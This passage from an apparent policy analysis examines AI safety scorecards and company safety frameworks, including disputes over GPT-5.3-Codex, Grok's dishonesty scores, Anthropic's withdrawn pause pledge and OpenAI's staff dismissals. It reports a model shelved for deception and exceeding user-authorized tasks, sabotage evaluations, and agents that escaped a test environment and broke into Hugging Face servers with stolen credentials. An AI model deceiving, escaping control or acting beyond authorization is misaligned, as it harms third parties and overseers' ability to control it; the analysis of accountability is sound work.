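Mistral told the news site Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral says its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and it considers open models a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards through further training. But Mistral also lost marks for having no safety framework, which it could publish without closing its models.

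A more general objection is that the Future of Life Institute is a campaigner. Early in 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Axios pointed out that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published.

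Some indicators also reflect policy positions. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another is how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still lose marks for opposing a bill.

These two indicators probably have little effect on the ranking. Both belong to the information sharing category, which has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the total score. If the experts weighted the ten equally, these two together could change a company's score by at most 0.14, which is less than the gap between any two of the top four companies. The panel's views could also make it grade the other indicators more strictly, but that is harder to check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

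### Other trackers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates AI companies' safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it uses 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the principle to 100% for exemplary measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies this approach to twelve companies. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

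Framework ratings are well suited to catching a company that rewrites its policy to promise less, since its score should fall even if it never breaks a rule. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores than in October 2024, although changes in its method may have contributed. A company could still earn an excellent rating for a framework it ignores.

Zach Stein-Perlman runs two trackers. AI Lab Watch evaluates what companies do to prevent catastrophes, and AISafetyClaims.org examines what they say about the safety of their models. When the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, neither had changed since September 2025. The institute had used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research but had to add the newer work itself. A tracker run by one person can easily lapse, and a developer that breaks its promise after that has little to fear from it. The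 Midas Project, a watchdog group, also tracks changes to companies' policies.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a different kind of index on 1 December. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around refusals. The testers need access only to the model, so a company gains no advantage from secrecy. The index is meant to help people choose a model, and it might reach buyers more easily than a report on corporate policy. But a model can reliably refuse harmful requests even if its developer skipped the outside tests it had promised or left the weights poorly guarded.

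### How far the scorecards agree

The main scorecards rank the best-known companies in nearly the same order:

| Company | White House indicators met, 2024 | SaferAI framework rating, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | D+ (1.32) |
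| xAI | Not scored | 18% | F (0.65) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in every column, Google and Meta come next, and xAI is last in both scorecards that include it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the scorecards share sources. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and uses some of its evidence, and all three groups rely heavily on what the companies publish. If Anthropic and OpenAI simply write more about safety than the other companies, all three groups could rate them too highly.

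The scorecards differ far more in the scores they give than in how they rank the companies. OpenAI met 83% of the White House indicators but scored 33% on its framework. Both figures can be right, since publishing some evidence of a safety measure is much easier than having an exemplary policy. But OpenAI could quote the first figure and a critic the second, and a customer who saw only one could be badly misled.

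The choice of companies also limits what a buyer can learn. The AI Safety Index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. An agency could compare either with Anthropic using *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates only their written policies. The White House scores also cover conduct, but they describe the companies as they were in 2024.

### Effects on buyers and companies

A low score enforces a promise only if it has consequences for the company. The trade publication eWeek considered the AI Safety Index more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking their products (*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*). A purchasing department could use it that way, but neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute reports that any buyer, insurer, investor or government has based a decision on their scores. Legislators draw on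 the companies' safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but that is different from using ratings of those frameworks.

Scorecards may have more influence through campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information. An AI safety scorecard could work the same way if activists used it to persuade staff or customers to leave.

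Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it. Tegmark is not a neutral judge, and the number of answers is weak evidence of impact. Five of the eight companies then in the index had also answered for the December 2025 edition. The index now covers nine, and xAI has since stopped answering. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly just by answering. But the survey has drawn out some details that companies had not published, including about their whistleblower policies.

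Meta is the most plausible example of a company improving after a bad grade. It rose from a D in December 2025 to a D+ in July 2026, and from sixth place to fourth, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But four other companies also published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, and the panel noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after its leadership changed. Either the deadlines or the new leadership could explain Meta's improvement without any influence from the index.

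If scores started to affect sales, companies would look for the easiest way to raise them. Nvidia might have gained its missing point with one sentence saying that it uses its own insider-threat product on its models. That disclosure would be useful, but it would not make any model safer if Nvidia was already using the product.

The institute's influence would be easier to judge from recommendations that require companies to give up some freedom to compete. In July 2026 it urged Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment to pause, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group. If either company did so soon afterwards, without a new law requiring it, there would be much stronger evidence that the index had changed the company's conduct.

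## Safety frameworks that were kept, reinterpreted or rewritten

Scorecards mostly grade what companies have written. It is harder to judge whether a company follows its own safety framework when doing so would delay a launch, but several disputes since 2024 provide some evidence.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Each promised to follow a safety framework and to publish it before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if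 it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. A signatory can therefore weaken its framework without clearly breaking them. The commitments name no one to decide whether a company has kept its word.

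The promise to publish is easy to check. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project said in a press release (EIN Presswire, 2025) that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitments. METR's list of companies with a framework in December 2025 includes ten of the original 16. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were by then ten months late. Some could argue that they had no model advanced enough for the commitments to cover. None of the six seems to have been penalised.

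The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four of its cases from 2025 and early 2026, involving OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The article is an advocate's case for stronger regulation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents support most of its factual claims about those two companies, though not always its conclusions.

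### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says it was the first model the company had treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect a model rated High in cybersecurity from theft and to stop customers from misusing it. For "large-scale internal deployment", in which OpenAI's own staff use the model, the company must also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills could sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of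 the company's systems.

The system card describes extensive protections against misuse by customers. In a note on misalignment, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions of the framework.

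The dispute is about two neighbouring columns in the framework. The risk column says that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI applies the condition to the safeguards too, which is a possible reading, since a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk beside it. But a reader who wanted to know what OpenAI had to do would look in the safeguards column, where a High rating alone is enough to trigger the requirement. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

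OpenAI could have accepted the requirement and tried to meet it, for example by arguing that the model lacked autonomy, which the framework lists as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment. The system card suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to produce convincing evidence. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI probably had not met it.

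The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour, although the model was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it.

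OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking skills differently from uncertainty about its autonomy. It could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, so it assumed the model had them. It could not measure autonomy well either, but it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. That conclusion may have been correct, but unlike the first, it let the launch go ahead without more work.

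By 10 February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Its spokesperson said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. The Midas Project replied that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

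The state sued OpenAI that November over inadequate safeguards during testing. OpenAI's hacking incident had already happened by then, so the lawsuit can't be attributed solely to the Codex release. After the incident but before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

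### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the meaning of "new"

Google's dispute was about when an updated model needs a new evaluation. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run one whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

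The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the company said that "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that Google had let people use it for seven days while citing tests of its predecessor.

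The inference is plausible but not proven. The two scores also overstate the change, because a mode designed for hard problems should beat the ordinary model. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Still, 84.6% looks like a material increase by almost any standard, and it is unclear why Google ran more evaluations if the old ones were sufficient.

Google may still have kept its promise. The words Gallagher quotes require an evaluation, which Google says it did, but they don't require it to publish the results at launch. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company tested the model properly or ran a few quick checks after a campaigner's email.

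### Grok Code Fast 1 and a numerical limit

xAI's case should have been the simplest, because its framework included a number. Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months late. The fuller version barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when put under pressure. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

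xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply, since it had designed the model for writing code. There is something to this. MASK tests what a model tells people, and a programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care how it answers loaded questions. But as Gallagher describes it, the limit had no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a greater risk with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats, which would make dishonesty more worrying in a coding agent.

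If Gallagher's description of the limit is accurate, this is the clearest breach of the four. A limit is hard to distinguish from no limit if the company announces an exception only when it needs one. Stating the limit as a number did make the problem obvious, because 71.9% could not have been compared with a promise to deploy only "sufficiently honest" models.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate of 49%", but it must be the rate of dishonesty, since 49% honesty would break the rule. A score so close to the limit may mean that xAI worked to meet it, or that it kept testing until a version passed. One result cannot show which.

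### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strictest promise of the four companies. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy set increasingly strict safety levels. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the third level, which required strong protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. More dangerous abilities required a fourth level, which Anthropic had not yet fully defined.

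Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and the policy states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic thereby withdrew its general promise to stop if safeguards were not ready.

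Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether a pause would increase the total risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and three rivals add 1.5 each, for a total of 5. If the careful developer pauses and each rival's contribution rises by 0.2 as it takes over customers and staff, the total rises to 5.1. If each rival's contribution rises by only 0.1, the total falls to 4.8. Anthropic gives no estimate of how much rivals' contributions would rise, and it would be very hard to produce one.

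Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this evidence was too weak to persuade them. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from safety.

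The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the unfinished levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

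Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

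When a company decides for itself whether its promise applies, making the promise harder to keep also makes it more tempting to decide that it does not apply. Outsiders would find a biased judgement about a model's abilities much harder to detect than a launch without safeguards. Officials who rate government contractors face a similar temptation, and some avoid giving low grades because they are so damaging. A company can respond to this problem by withdrawing the promise, but it can also let somebody else judge whether the promise applies.

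Version 3.0 does a little of this. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. In a separate review about once a year, outside reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and promises to grade its progress publicly, but it does not treat the goals as binding.

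Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match. Neither condition covers the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included an exception for such a rival, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

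### The case against the rewrite

Critics can accept most of Anthropic's facts and still object that it should have foreseen that competitors might not pause, since it already had competitors when it first made the promise in September 2023. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic answers that it had expected governments to act by the time the hardest requirements applied. That explains the original promise, but it also means that the promise depended on a condition many readers had not noticed.

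A promise to pause is valuable mainly because keeping it will require sacrifice. From 2023 Anthropic could benefit from the promise in its dealings with safety-minded customers, staff and officials, and it withdrew it before making the largest part of that sacrifice. Gallagher also objects that Anthropic had written a separate, much less detailed document to comply with SB 53, so the law never enforced the detailed policy.

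Other reactions were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also raises the concern that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic seemed to think it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

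By July, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", as Axios reported. GovAI had feared this, but the other companies were not necessarily following Anthropic. All four faced the same competition, and the other three might have weakened their promises anyway.

Anthropic had also kept an important part of the old policy. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards as a precaution, without firm evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and developed better filters to block help with weapons to do so. But on 14 May it had narrowed that level's security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Previously the policy had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that so few employees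 could steal a model that the change hardly affected the risk. That may be true, but Anthropic invited suspicion by changing the requirement in the month it first applied.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

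OpenAI appears to have kept a promise here, but it is not clear which one. Its April 2025 framework requires it to reduce severe risks sufficiently before releasing a High-capability model, and lets company leaders make the final decision. The framework sets no passing threshold for deception. OpenAI may have applied a newer or unpublished standard, in which case it did more than the 2025 text required.

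There are three plausible explanations for the decision, and they are hard to separate:

- *Law.* SB 53 made it risky to ignore the framework, and OpenAI had already faced one accusation of doing so. The fine itself was no great threat. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, about Anthropic's rate in early 2026, earns the maximum of $1 million per violation in less than half an hour. A lawsuit or a stricter law would have been more worrying.
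- *Reputation.* OpenAI had already had a hacking incident that year, and a second failure would have been harder to excuse. Customers also had a selfish reason to care. An agent that deceives its users or does things they have not authorized is a bad product, so the people harmed would have included those who pay OpenAI.
- *The company's own judgement.* OpenAI's safety staff may have thought the model was dangerous and persuaded its leaders. Jain's explanation fits this, but a company would probably describe the decision the same way if it mainly feared bad publicity.

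The customers' interest makes Astra a weak test of whether OpenAI would hold back a model to protect outsiders. A better test would be a model that worked perfectly for its users but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The delay also seems to have been short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) covered the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving up a month or two of sales is a real sacrifice when competing with other developers, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If that continues for several models, it will be much better evidence than one cancelled launch.

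### Fast detection and few visible costs

Outsiders usually learned of these cases quickly:

| Case | Who drew attention to it | How long it took | Reported cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Seoul frameworks | The Midas Project | Nine days after the deadline | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own note, then the Midas Project | Five days at most | None clearly linked to the release |
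| Gemini 3 Deep Think | The Midas Project | Apparently about a week | None |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | The Midas Project | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic's withdrawn promise | Anthropic | Immediate | Criticism, but no known loss of business |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal | Before the planned release | A delayed launch, for being cautious |

In the repeated-dealing model, p was therefore high for the disputes that became public, while the terms for agreement that a breach had occurred and for the loss that followed were weak. But p was high partly because campaigners found most of these cases by comparing a published framework with a published score or report. A company that skipped an internal test and published nothing would not appear in the table. Publishing more makes a company easier to accuse, so a lack of complaints about a secretive developer is not evidence of good conduct.

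The four companies may have suffered losses from these disputes even though the cost column is empty. Only Google had a publicly traded parent at the time, and a dispute over one mode of one model would hardly move Alphabet's share price. Some customers may have quietly chosen another supplier. But any loss was too small or too private for anyone to report, and other developers can be deterred only by losses they know about.

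### Why a track record handles rewriting poorly

A company that rewrites a promise before breaking it has no breach on its record. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore seems never to have broken the promise it withdrew, so the withdrawal would not appear on a list of breaches.

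Suppose one company makes ten promises, keeps nine and openly breaks one. Another makes the same ten, withdraws the five hardest shortly before they would apply, and keeps the rest. The first company has kept 90% of its promises and the second 100% if they are judged by the text in force at the time, but the second has kept 50% if it is judged by the original ten.

Always using the original text would also be a problem, because some revisions are improvements. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. This could be a sensible correction or a convenient loosening, and a purchasing officer has little chance of telling which. Even an expert might need to know what the company's tests were like at the time.

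Frequent revisions make the promises harder to track. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after the version 3.0 rewrite. The policy includes a helpful list of changes, but some entries are more detailed than others. The 2024 entry explains the main changes one by one, while the version 3.0 entry contains only the description "comprehensive rewrite" and a link to the announcement. To find out exactly which promises were removed, a reader has to compare the old and new policies.

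No company can edit the Seoul commitments alone, though one clause lets a company's approach "evolve". Anthropic's refusal to pause unilaterally is hard to reconcile with the commitments' promise not to deploy a dangerous model "at all", but Anthropic published its reasons, and the clause probably covers the change.

Reinterpretation can also turn into rewriting. Once OpenAI adds the autonomy condition to its framework, as it said it would, a model like GPT-5.3-Codex will comply without dispute. Anyone who reads only the updated framework will have no reason to suspect that the requirement once looked stricter.

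A sensible customer would trust a company's new promises less if it had withdrawn old ones. If a company tends to withdraw half of its burdensome promises before they apply, a new one is worth roughly half as much as it appears, even if the company has never broken a promise. A customer who saw only a record of breaches would trust the new promise fully.

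## Pressure on AI companies from staff, users and the press

The disputes over safety frameworks did the companies little visible harm, but staff, users and journalists have sometimes made an AI company change course within days. OpenAI changed course on its exit agreements in 2024 and, in part, on its Pentagon contract in early 2026. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a harder case because it also affected who could report a breach.

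### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published a story by Kelsey Piper about the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreement barred them from ever criticizing the company and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, as Getahun explained in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

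OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they declined to sign. People close to the company thought this was a change of policy. A day later its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling vested equity and apologized, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published a second story showing Altman's signature on documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without reading closely, but the signature made his apology less convincing.

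The news caused an uproar among OpenAI's staff, who often received most of their expected pay in equity. On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

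This case was easy to win partly because Piper had the document, so nobody had to argue about what OpenAI had promised or whether a vague term applied. The remedy was also easy to carry out, since OpenAI only had to send a message. If it had never cancelled any equity, as it said, it gave up a threat but no money.

OpenAI had threatened people it needed. Every current employee could expect to receive the same papers eventually, so staff had a selfish reason to object. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested equity and comes to think there is a 5% chance that OpenAI will one day cancel it. The equity is then worth $100,000 less to the engineer, who can probably find a job with a competitor. This resembles the market studies of misconduct, in which firms lost the most trust when they cheated the people they dealt with.

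In the same month, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a well-known safety team. In 2023 it had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Staff left and criticized the company in public, but OpenAI did not restore the team. Doing so would have been much more expensive than the decision it did reverse, because it would have taken computing power away from products and other research.

The exit agreements were only one way to keep employees quiet. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection against retaliation. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Jacob Hilton, a signatory, credited OpenAI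 for its reversal but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

### Users and the Pentagon contract

On Friday 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems. By Saturday, Anthropic's Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and by Monday it led on all phone systems, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sensor Tower (2026) also published its own figures on people deleting ChatGPT, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* gave the fall in downloads:

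| ChatGPT's mobile app | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls on 28 February, compared with the day before | +295% | Sensor Tower |
| US uninstalls per day from 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days | +200% | Sensor Tower |
| US downloads on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% | eWeek |
| One-star reviews in Apple's store on 28 February | +775% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

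The 200% figure is the most useful, because it covers four days and compares them with a whole month. It means three times as many people as usual deleted the app each day. How many users OpenAI lost depends on the usual number, which the percentages do not give. If 0.1% of US users normally delete the app each day, four days at triple the rate would remove an extra 0.8%, and a month would remove an extra 6%.

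Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they don't show how long the surge lasted. ChatGPT remained far larger than Claude, with about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip. ContentGrip also reported that Claude's web traffic had grown nearly 300% over a year, so Claude was probably gaining users quickly before the dispute.

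Uninstalls and downloads are also poor measures of lost revenue. Someone who deletes the app can keep using ChatGPT in a browser, and many of those who left may never have paid. But losing fairly few paying customers would have made the contract a bad deal for OpenAI. The contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). At $20 a month, OpenAI would lose that much revenue if about 830,000 subscribers cancelled for a year, a number equal to a third of 1% of ChatGPT's daily mobile users.

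OpenAI responded quickly. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract so that its systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens. This conceded one of the most controversial points, although OpenAI kept the contract. Altman also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision". Staff and commentators were criticizing the deal at the same time as users, so it is hard to say how much the uninstalls contributed to the concession.

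Users were reacting to a company agreeing to work with the military on terms its competitor had refused, which was easy to understand. They do not seem to have reacted to the safety frameworks. On 24 February, four days before Claude reached the top of the iPhone chart, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Earlier that month, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, and no comparable wave of uninstalls followed. Many new Claude users may have believed they were choosing the safer company, and they may have been right, but they rewarded Anthropic for its stand against the Pentagon in the same week it weakened its main safety commitment.

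### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company.

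On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that each had violated policy more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publicly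 describe any specific violation.

The researchers gave a different account in their posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- *Korbak* was told orally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and replied that talking to METR was his job.
- *Balesni* was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.
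- *Wang* was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that IT had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article about the models on 1 September.

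Nobody outside the company can settle this from the public evidence. A firm that handles dangerous technology has to protect its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Both accounts could also be partly true. Korbak might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what he reasonably thought his job required, particularly since the three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for such investigations as it went along.

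But the lack of detail matters even if OpenAI was right. Employees who know only that three people who worked with outsiders lost OpenAI's trust can't tell what would get them fired, such as sending a particular file to a particular person, so they may stop talking to outsiders altogether. The researchers said that this was already happening to their former colleagues. Forlini also described continuing controversy inside the company, though neither account measures how many people have become more cautious.

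### Why insiders and evaluators have to be able to speak

Comparing published documents does not show campaigners whether a company skipped an internal test, so finding out often depends on an employee or an evaluator with access to the company's systems.

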